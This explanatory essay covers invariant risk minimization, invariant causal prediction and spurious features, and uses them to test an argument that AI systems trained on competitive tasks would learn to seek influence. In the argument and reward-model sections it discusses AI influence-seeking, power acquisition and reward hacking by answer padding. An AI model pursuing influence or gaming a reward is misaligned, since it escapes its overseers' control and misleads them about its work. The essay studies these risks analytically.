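# Invariant features across training environments and what learners end up encoding

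## The argument that constant features get learned

A learner in more than one setting encounters some features that change and others that stay constant. Machine-learning researchers who study invariance examine which features stay constant and whether a learner comes to rely on them. Some writers on AI risk apply similar reasoning to motives. They suggest that if every task an AI system trains on rewards the same thing, the system may develop a motive to pursue it.

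Humans are the usual model for this reasoning. People seek status (rank and respect among others) in societies that otherwise have little in common. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, points out that the markers of status vary as much as cultures do, from money to military success, but the drive persists. Many people plan careers over decades to win prestige in settings their ancestors never knew. One explanation is that those ancestors lived in very different habitats, but always in groups whose members competed for rank. *How the Social Environment Shaped the Evolution of Mind*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that dominance hierarchies are ubiquitous in human and animal societies and that the pressures of living in them shaped the human mind. By the same reasoning, an AI system trained on many different tasks that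 all reward gaining influence would learn to seek influence.

### Environments, features, rewards and weights

An environment here is one set of conditions under which a learner collects data or experience. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues treat different locations, times, measurement conditions and outside interventions as different environments. A hospital, a game level, a kind of task or an ancestral habitat can each be an environment.

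A feature is any property of the input or situation that a learner can use to predict or to act. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a program that must tell cows from camels in photographs. The animal's shape is a feature, and so is the green pasture behind most of the cows. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, and it fails for a cow on a beach. Pasture is therefore a spurious feature, one that predicts well in training but fails once conditions change. Ordinary training pools all the pictures and may well rely on the grass. Invariant risk minimization, the method that gives the paper its title, instead looks for a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment.

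Labelled pictures come with right answers, but an agent that plays a game or writes and runs code usually learns from a reward, a number that scores how things went. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the training process credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow, where later rewards count for less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* identifies this sum, called the return, as what reinforces an action, rather than the reward at any one moment. Training uses reward in this sense to change the learner, and that alone doesn't show whether the learner ever comes to want reward or anything else.

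In a neural network, learning means adjusting the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting them. The process expresses the network's error as a single number, the loss, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

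$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Reinforcement learning takes the same kind of step to make actions with high returns more probable. The network's final weights result from a very large number of these small corrections, and nobody decides during training what the network will encode.

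### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Training in many environments encodes what stays constant across them.
2. Human evolution was training of this kind. Habitats varied, competitive group life did not, and humans came to seek status.
3. The tasks on which developers train AI systems vary in subject matter but share a competitive structure, in which one party's payoff depends on doing better than rivals, and gaining influence therefore pays in all of them.
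4. A learner encodes such a structure as a goal: it comes to pursue influence.
5. So an AI system would learn a constant competitive structure, and would learn to seek influence from it, whatever the variety of its tasks.

The conclusion matters because varying the training data is an obvious remedy for spurious features. Adding photographs of cows on beaches, in barns and on roads would weaken the link between cows and grass. But if the argument is right, adding tasks in law, chemistry and logistics would not reduce influence-seeking, because they would add only surface variety, meaning differences between tasks that don't change the pattern of what is rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a related heuristic, that goals more consistently correlated with reward are more likely to be learned, and gives resource acquisition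 as a possible example.

"Influence" here covers money, territory, votes, control of machines and continued sway over outcomes generally. An agent may pursue it as an end or as a means.

Other arguments lead to the same worry, and objections to one often don't apply to the others. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, supposes that training searches over many policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A policy that sought influence and understood its situation would score well on almost any objective, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. His argument doesn't require competition within the training tasks, so showing that the tasks are peaceful would refute premise 3 but not his argument. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that power helps with almost any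 aim, and an agent might work this out for itself. Language models also encounter rank constantly in human text, as Barkett (2026) notes in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, so they could learn status behaviour from that text without being rewarded for it.

### Genes and weights

Premise 2 treats natural selection as a form of training, and the comparison holds up to a point. Organisms differ slightly in their genes, and variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. After many generations, the population has traits that nobody designed. Like gradient descent, natural selection works through small changes, without foresight.

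Natural selection also averages over environments. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) come close to stating premise 1 for biology when they write that all adaptations evolved in response to repeating elements of past environments. In later work, they explain that a change to the brain spreads if it helps on balance, summed across the species' whole range and over many generations. They say the resulting design reflects the long-enduring structure of ancestral tasks to an unknown but high degree. This sum over range and generations is analogous to the pooled loss in ordinary training.

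Natural selection provides a much cruder signal than gradient descent, though. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight at every step, while selection acts on the whole genome through a single number, how many descendants an organism leaves. Genes also affect behaviour less directly than weights do, because they build a brain that then learns over a lifetime, whereas a network's weights produce its outputs directly.

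Steven Byrnes explains in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that the human case can be mapped onto AI in more than one way. The training run can correspond to all of evolution, or to a single lifetime, with the genes as the program that engineers wrote beforehand. The choice makes a large difference to premise 2. If a lifetime is the right comparison, an inborn status drive corresponds to something developers put in by hand, so it is poor evidence about what a model learns from training alone.

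There is a further difference that bears directly on competition. In the simplest model of selection, suppose a share $p$ of a population carries some gene variant. Carriers leave $f$ offspring on average, and the population as a whole averages $\bar f$. The share in the next generation is

$$p' = p\,\frac{f}{\bar f}$$

so the variant spreads only if its carriers beat the average. Selection has rivalry built into its arithmetic. The rule for updating a weight contains no such term, and a network can improve without any other network doing worse. Many reinforcement-learning methods do compare each attempt at a task with the average of the model's other attempts, but these attempts normally run separately, and none can gain by getting in another's way. For an AI system, competition has to come from the tasks themselves.

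### A constant condition is not an invariant relation

Premise 3 moves quickly from "competition is always present" to "gaining influence always pays". The first claim describes a constant condition, which is a circumstance present in every training environment. The second describes an invariant relation, which is a link between a feature and the reward that stays the same across all the environments compared.

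A condition can be constant even when a relation involving it is not invariant. Someone may have had a boss in all five offices where they worked, but flattering the boss may have led to promotion in three and backfired in the other two. A relation can also be invariant when the condition it depends on is not constant. An umbrella keeps a walker dry in the rain in every city, though no city has rain every day.

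Let $C = 1$ when competition is present, let $G$ be the influence an agent gains, and let $R$ be its reward. Competition is a constant condition if $P_e(C=1) = 1$ in every environment $e$. Influence has an invariant relation to reward if the expected reward for a given gain, $\mathbb{E}_e[R \mid G = g]$, is the same function of $g$ in every $e$. Neither statement implies the other.

Training can favour attempts that gain more influence only if the agent gains more on some attempts than on others. If more influence brings more reward in every environment, the training updates from all of them push the agent towards influence, even if the size of the reward varies between them. If the environments have only the presence of competition in common, one task may reward speed, another concealment and a third a generous bargain, so the updates' effects on influence could partly cancel.

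Human evolution may have involved constant rivalry without a constant way to win. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, find hunting and variable climates unsatisfying as explanations of human intelligence and social problems more convincing, which fits premise 2. But Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, follow the biologist Richard Alexander in describing social competition as an arms race in cleverness, language and coalition building. Rivals are always present in an arms race, but what it takes to beat them keeps changing.

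A constant condition raises another difficulty, which a small calculation brings out. Suppose a model predicts

$$\hat y = ux + vc + b$$

where $x$ varies from case to case and $c$ is 1 if rivals are present and 0 if they are not. If rivals are present in all the training data, $c$ is always 1 and only the sum $v + b$ affects the output. Every way of dividing that sum between $v$ and $b$ fits the data equally well. With everything in $b$, the model carries on exactly as before when the rivals disappear. With everything in $v$, that part of its output disappears with them. Gradient descent that starts with both at zero gives $v$ and $b$ identical corrections at every step, so it ends with an even split, for no reason that has anything to do with rivals. Real networks are far more complicated, but they face the same gap in the data. Experience of competition alone does not determine what a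 learner will do without it, and the answer depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

### Default, fact or goal

Saying that a learner "encodes" competition is still ambiguous. Imagine three siblings who grow up in a home where money is always short and later become well off. Ada turns off every light when she leaves a room and never thinks about why. Leo knows that the family was poor, budgeted accordingly when he was young, and budgets differently now. Mia wants money, so she saves far more than she needs and keeps finding new ways to get more.

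Ada has a default, which is behaviour that a learner produces without checking whether the circumstance that made it useful is present. Leo has a represented fact about the world, which he can revise. Mia has a goal under Ngo and colleagues' working definition, which says that a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

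An observer might have had trouble telling the three apart while the family was poor. They could be just as hard to tell apart in an AI agent whose training tasks all include rivals. The agent might guard its resources out of habit, even when alone. It might expect other agents to be competitors and act accordingly until something corrects that expectation. Or it might choose actions because it predicts that they will increase its influence, including in situations unlike anything in training. Premise 4 depends on this third possibility. Evidence that a model represents competition internally does not establish the third possibility, since any agent that competes well probably has to represent its rivals somehow.

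The human case has the same ambiguity. Tyre reads status seeking as a goal because people pursue status through long and novel plans. In a reply to Tyre's post, Byrnes traces much of it to a narrower reward, which the brain produces when another person feels good while thinking about or dealing with oneself. Such a reward would lead to a great deal of status seeking, but in new conditions it could lead people to pursue something other than status, for instance if they became addicted to flattering digital friends.

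### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is that training encodes what stays constant. Work relevant to it includes the mathematics of invariant prediction, experiments in which a misleading feature never varies during training, and research on ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent matters because a learner that could use a constant feature might still learn a different one that is easier to pick up. For premise 2, the evidence comes from evolutionary biology, on what selection fixes in advance and what it leaves to learning, and from research on status across human societies.

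Premise 3 is about the tasks that developers actually use, so settling it requires examining those tasks and how they are scored. Experiments on the motives of language models bear on premise 4 if they put the model in situations where a default, a belief and a goal would lead to different behaviour. The most direct test of the conclusion would be to train agents on many tasks that share a competitive structure and then remove the competition.

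## How comparing environments separates stable from unstable features

The cow on the beach is a real example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper then measured the problem using camera traps, which an animal's heat or movement sets off, so no photographer chooses the background. A network trained on images from ten sites in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine other sites in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the unfamiliar sites. The mix of species was similar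 in the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

A perfect score on the training pictures doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a network could classify every training picture of cows and camels correctly by labeling mostly green pictures as cows and mostly beige ones as camels, and memorizing the few exceptions. The network would then label a new picture of a cow on sand as a camel.

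Comparing places would expose the shortcut, but standard practice tends to hide the differences between them. MNIST, a well-known image dataset, consists of digits that different people wrote under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards information about which patterns hold for every writer.

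### Why direct causes keep their relation to the target

The formal way of comparing environments, invariant causal prediction, comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed finding the causes of a quantity by looking for predictors whose relation to it stays the same in every environment. Their paper, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, appeared in the Royal Statistical Society's journal in 2016.

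In a room with an electric heater and a thermometer, the heater's power affects the room's temperature, which in turn affects the thermometer's reading. Someone outside the room could predict the temperature from either the power or the reading. If somebody turns the heater up, the room still warms by the usual amount per watt, because the way the heater warms air hasn't changed. But if somebody hangs the thermometer in the sun, a reading of 30 degrees no longer corresponds to the same room temperature.

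In general, suppose that a target $Y$ gets its value from

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon)$$

where $X_S$ stands for the direct causes of $Y$, $g$ is the mechanism that turns them into a value of $Y$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects $Y$. Every other variable has an equation of its own. An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the equation for $Y$ alone. So if $\varepsilon$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere, $Y$ behaves the same way given its direct causes in every environment, however much the causes themselves vary. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, call this the modularity condition.

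The relation between a target and the features that predict it can break across environments in two ways. If the target is a room's temperature, opening a window breaks the relation by intervening on the target itself. The relation can also break because the features are the wrong set of causes. The position of the heater's dial, for example, is only an indirect cause of the temperature, and its relation to the temperature fails when a fuse blows.

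Peters and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The statistician takes every subset of the candidate predictors, fits a regression of $Y$ on it in each environment, and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the leftover errors agree across environments. The procedure returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of real causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever that set passes, every returned variable belongs to it, so the procedure returns a false cause at most 5% of the time.

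Gene-knockout experiments, in which biologists disable one gene and record the activity of the others, illustrate this. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so a model with no predictors fails the test. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two datasets was no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

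With a single environment, the procedure identifies no causes, because the empty set passes automatically and so no variable can belong to every passing subset. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the procedure can identify.

The procedure doesn't suit photographs, though. Thirty candidate predictors already have more than a billion subsets, and a photograph has far more than thirty pixels. It also makes little sense to ask which pixel causes a picture to show a cow.

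### Two predictors, two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce their own method with an example that has the same shape as the heated room. $X_1$ (the heater) causes $Y$ (the temperature), and $Y$ causes $X_2$ (the thermometer):

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1)$$

$\text{Gaussian}(0,v)$ means random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $v$. $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ by linear regression.

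With $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of $X_1$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_1$. Both equal $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient is 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. With both variables, the regression has two noisy estimates of $Y$ to combine. $X_1$ misses $Y$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ misses it by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its noise:

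$$\hat\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}, \qquad \hat\alpha_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}$$

These weights depend on $\sigma^2$, and so does the coefficient when $X_2$ is the only predictor.

| Regression of $Y$ on | Coefficients when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
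| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first rule is the same in both environments, and it is by far the least accurate in both. The thermometer indicates the temperature very accurately as long as nobody tampers with it.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and minimizes the average error. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled data behave like one environment with $\sigma^2 = 15$, and ERM gives $X_1$ a weight of about 0.06 and $X_2$ about 0.94. In a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.88, while predicting from $X_1$ alone has an error of 0.1. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider an environment that fixes $X_2$ at a million, where the pooled rule would predict a temperature of roughly 937,500. Across all environments that intervene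 on $X_1$ and $X_2$, only the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has a finite worst-case error.

In this example, ordinary training in two environments put nearly all the weight on the relation that changed between them, because it predicted better than the constant one. This matters for premise 1 of the argument about influence, that training in many environments encodes what stays constant.

Minimizing the largest error in any environment does slightly worse in this example than minimizing the average error. The noisier environment always has the larger error, so the procedure returns the best rule for that environment, which gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.952. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment doesn't dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this is still equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the errors.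 For these two environments, minimizing any weighted average gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

Another family of methods, domain adaptation, looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. That requirement is wrong here because it excludes $X_1$, whose relation to $Y$ is the same in both environments even though its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

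Matching can also do harm when the distribution of the answers shifts. Suppose half the cases are positive in one environment and nine in ten in another. A classifier whose features have the same distribution in both must call the same share of cases positive in both. If that share is half, it gets at least 40% of the second environment wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues put its accuracy there at 20% at most, but the arithmetic allows up to 60%.)

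Invariant causal prediction also fails here because it requires the residuals to have the same variance in every environment. The residuals from a regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

### The objective and the gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) drops the requirement of equal noise and can work on raw inputs such as pixels. It splits the predictor into two parts. The representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. The objective is

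$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R_e(w \circ \Phi) \le R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \text{ and every classifier } w'$$

The sum runs over the training environments $e$, $R_e$ is the risk, or average error, in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. Minimizing the sum aims for low error, as in ERM. The constraint after "such that" adds that a single classifier $w$ must be the best possible one in every training environment separately, meaning that no other classifier $w'$ using the same features has a lower risk in any of them.

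In the example, a representation that keeps both variables violates the constraint because the best weights are (0.091, 0.909) in one environment and (0.048, 0.952) in the other. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies it with $w = 1$. A representation that discards both variables also satisfies the constraint, but it predicts badly, so the first half of the objective rules it out.

Solving this exactly is hard because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimization problem for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a simpler method, penalizing the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, works poorly even in the small example. If $\Phi$ shrinks $X_2$ almost to nothing, the best classifier needs a very large weight on it to compensate. The penalty therefore grows as $\Phi$ gets closer to ignoring $X_2$, and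 vanishes only when $\Phi$ ignores it completely.

Their practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction and replaces the classifier with a single number fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, D_e^2 \Big), \qquad \text{where } D_e = \frac{d}{dw}\, R_e(w\,\Phi) \ \text{ at } w = 1$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the penalty, in which $w$ scales all the predictions up or down. The gradient $D_e$ measures how fast the error in environment $e$ changes as $w$ moves slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero, the predictions already have the best scale for that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

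For squared error and a predictor $f$, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)]$. For $f = X_1$, it is zero in both environments. For the pooled rule, it is about $+0.59$ in the first environment and $-0.59$ in the second, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this rule. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they can't cancel.

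Only two linear combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ have no penalty in either environment: $\hat Y = X_1$ and the useless rule $\hat Y = 0$. The error term favours the first. But predicting from $X_1$ alone has such large errors in training that it beats the pooled rule only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. The person who sets $\lambda$ therefore has to choose to accept larger training errors to get invariance.

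Ahuja and colleagues solve the problem another way. They give each environment its own classifier and make predictions with the average of the classifiers. They train the classifiers in turn, each to lower the error in its own environment. When no classifier can lower that error further by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, the average is an invariant predictor. They prove this under mild conditions, and in their experiments the results varied much less from run to run than those of the original method. They also note that a finite number of environments may allow invariant predictors besides the causal one, so the number and variety of environments matter.

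### Colored MNIST

The best-known early demonstration of IRM is an artificial task from the 2019 paper. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each MNIST image 0 if the digit was between 0 and 4, and 1 if it was between 5 and 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit could predict the label only 75% of the time. Finally, they assigned red to one label and green to the other and coloured the images to match, except in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment, which got the opposite colour.

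Colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit did in both training environments, but very poorly at test. Colour's correlation with the label differed between the training environments, while the digit's stayed the same.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

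The ERM model relied mainly on colour and did much worse than chance on the test set. IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was fairly close to that of the model with no access to colour. IRM's training data recorded which environment each image came from but did not identify colour as the problem.

Arjovsky and colleagues invented invariant risk minimization (IRM) because ordinary training does not reliably prefer invariant features. To get a model to learn the invariant rule, they had to keep the environments separate and add a penalty. IRM's success on coloured digits is therefore no evidence that an AI system trained in the usual way will encode what its tasks have in common. According to Lopez-Paz, the main training principle for large language models is maximum likelihood, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its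 training data and contains no such penalty.

The ERM results refute premise 1 as a general law. But both examples were designed so that the unstable feature is more predictive than the invariant one. They don't show what ERM does when the invariant feature is also the best predictor, as influence might be if it brought large rewards in every task.

### IRM on text and language models

Results outside such constructed tasks were disappointing for some years. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of IRM, concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He attributes this partly to labels, since "cow" or "camel" carries only a few bits of information about what to learn, and partly to the difficulty of the optimization. Early results on text were also mixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials in which IRM had no consistent advantage on naturally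 occurring differences between texts, such as genre. IRM did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

They also built the environments for their own experiments, using book reviews, news articles and film plots. A shortcut predicted the right label in two training environments, more strongly in one than in the other. In some versions the shortcut was an extra token in front of common words such as "the". Depending on the version, the label determined the shortcut, a hidden common cause influenced both, or the researchers kept mostly texts in which the two agreed. At test time, the link between shortcut and label was reversed.

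IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of text and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on the film plots, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On new data that resembled the training data, IRM was worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRM did better at test as the shortcut's strength differed more between the training environments. When the strength was identical, there was no variation for IRM to use, and it behaved like ERM.

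Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. One used short biographies, in which gender already predicts profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

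In the other experiment, the name Morgan Freeman tended to appear in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ERM model's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. A strong IRM penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, partly because opposite effects in the two classes cancelled, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a weaker penalty, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and overall accuracy barely changed. The names carry meaning from the language model's earlier training, so suppressing them seems to remove some useful information.

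All of these experiments trained only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. This isolates the effect of the penalty but doesn't show how IRM would perform if the whole model were trained.

The gains were smaller in a test on a larger model. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on reasoning problems. On four benchmarks, IRM scored 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than ERM on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Its penalty was sensitive to the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent).

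Cheng and colleagues' own method did much better, at 11.8 to 14.3 points above ERM. A stronger language model first wrote four versions of each problem, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with the same logical structure. During training, the method computes a separate gradient for each version and shrinks the update wherever the four gradients disagree. Much of the gain seems to have come from the rewritten problems. When the team averaged the four gradients, as ordinary training would, accuracy was only about four points below that of the full method. So pooled training can get a good part of the benefit without an invariance penalty if the problems vary enough on the surface while keeping the same structure.

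Researchers have also applied ideas about invariance to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and a language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proposes identifying the hidden variables that reflect real preferences, then training the reward model on those alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose scores on mathematical answers hardly changed with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). Both methods try to stop an unstable feature from affecting the reward, though neither is IRM.

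Arjovsky and colleagues suggest in passing that each episode of reinforcement learning could count as an environment, so that a policy would keep only the behaviour that leads to reward in all of them. This would remove habits that are rewarded in some tasks but not others. It would not remove influence-seeking if influence brought the same reward in every task, because that relation would be invariant.

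## When a misleading feature is constant in every training environment

A misleading feature can pass the same comparison, as a small change to the regression with the heater and the thermometer shows.

In the original version, the noise in the room's temperature differed between the two environments, so the best weight on the thermometer differed too. Suppose that the noise is now the same in both and only the heating differs:

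$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,v), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,10), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1)$$

As before, $X_1$ is the heater's power, $Y$ the temperature and $X_2$ the thermometer's reading. The variance $v$ is 10 in one building and 40 in the other. This gives the temperature variances of 20 and 50, so anyone looking at the data could tell the buildings apart.

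Write $s$ for the variance of the noise in $Y$ (here 10) and $t$ for the variance of the thermometer's noise (here 1). The best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are

$$\hat\alpha_1 = \frac{t}{s+t}, \qquad \hat\alpha_2 = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

Neither formula contains $v$, the variance of the heating, so both buildings give the weights 0.091 and 0.909. Adding more buildings that differed only in their heating would not change these weights. The table compares this rule with the causal one, first in training and then with the thermometer disconnected so that it always reads zero.

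| Rule | Training error, $v=10$ | Training error, $v=40$ | Error with $X_2=0$, $v=10$ | Error with $X_2=0$, $v=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat Y = X_1$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $\hat Y = 0.091X_1 + 0.909X_2$ | 0.91 | 0.91 | 18.3 | 43.1 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not exclude the second rule. Its penalty is zero in both buildings, so IRM chooses by the error term and picks the rule with a training error of 0.91 over the one with 10. Ordinary training picks the same rule, so both methods fail when the thermometer fails.

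The older procedure of Peters and colleagues avoids this mistake. The misleading rule passes their test too, since its leftover errors have the same variance in both buildings. But the heater alone also passes, and the procedure returns only the variables that appear in every passing subset. The result correctly identifies the heater as a cause and leaves open whether the thermometer is one. A learner trained to reduce its error can't settle on the heater alone, because that rule has eleven times the misleading rule's error in every training environment.

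Exposing the thermometer requires a different kind of variation. If the noise in $Y$ rises to 20 in the second building, the best weights there become 0.048 and 0.952, which again differ from those in the first building. A worse thermometer, with a noise variance of 10, also creates a mismatch by changing the weights to 0.5 and 0.5.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a linear model in which each misleading feature is a multiple of the target plus noise. If the multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

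### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that treating two random subsets of one dataset as separate environments reveals nothing, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable does create differences, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the relation the method is meant to find.

Their guarantee for linear models therefore requires a particular kind of variety, which they call linear general position. Suppose the input has $d$ features and the representation keeps $r$ independent dimensions of it. Take a candidate rule whose weights differ from those of the causal rule by a vector $x$, and define

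$$g_e(x) = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in $Y$. Apart from a factor of two, this is the gradient of the candidate's squared error in environment $e$, so it is zero if the candidate is the best rule there. The environments are in linear general position if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and if, for every $x$ other than zero, the vectors $g_e(x)$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Put loosely, every wrong rule has to be wrong in enough different ways.

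The two buildings fail this condition for any $r$. The misleading rule differs from the causal one by $x = (-0.909,\ 0.909)$, and $g_e(x)$ is zero in both buildings.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that almost no possible sets of environments lead to this kind of failure, so environments drawn at random would almost never have the problem. This is less reassuring when people design the environments. If one team writes all the tasks for an AI system, or the same scoring scheme is used for all of them, that shared source will make some things the same in every environment.

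The required number of environments also grows with the number of features. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give a sharper count for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their setup, a label of $+1$ or $-1$ shifts the average of some features by the same amount in every environment, and the average of $d_e$ other features by amounts that depend on the environment. Under mild technical conditions, with $E$ training environments and a linear model, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the invariant features if $E > d_e$ and relies on features that are not invariant otherwise.

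A combination of misleading features can have a constant relation to the label across training environments even when each feature's own relation varies. Suppose that grass and sunshine both tend to accompany cows, each with noise of variance 1. In the first country, the label shifts grass by 2 and sunshine by 1. In the second, it shifts grass by 1 and sunshine by 2. Their sum shifts by 3 in both countries, with the same noise, so a classifier that uses the sum passes the invariance test. It fails if a third country is added where both shifts are 1, because the sum then shifts by only 2. No other nonzero weighting of the two features shifts by the same amount in all three countries.

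Each new training environment generally rules out one combination of misleading features that would otherwise appear invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect data such as images to have far more misleading features than there are training environments. They show that a classifier using only misleading features can then have lower training error than the best invariant classifier.

Their result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in environments far enough from those used in training. If the misleading relation reverses there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that the IRM objective does not exclude such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture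 Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect encode which environment each example comes from.

Kamath and colleagues also ask when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. They consider a family of environments controlled by a few numerical parameters. If the data change continuously with those parameters, even infinitely many training environments may be too few. For example, a relation can hold for every value of a parameter from 0 to 0.25 and then break at some higher value.

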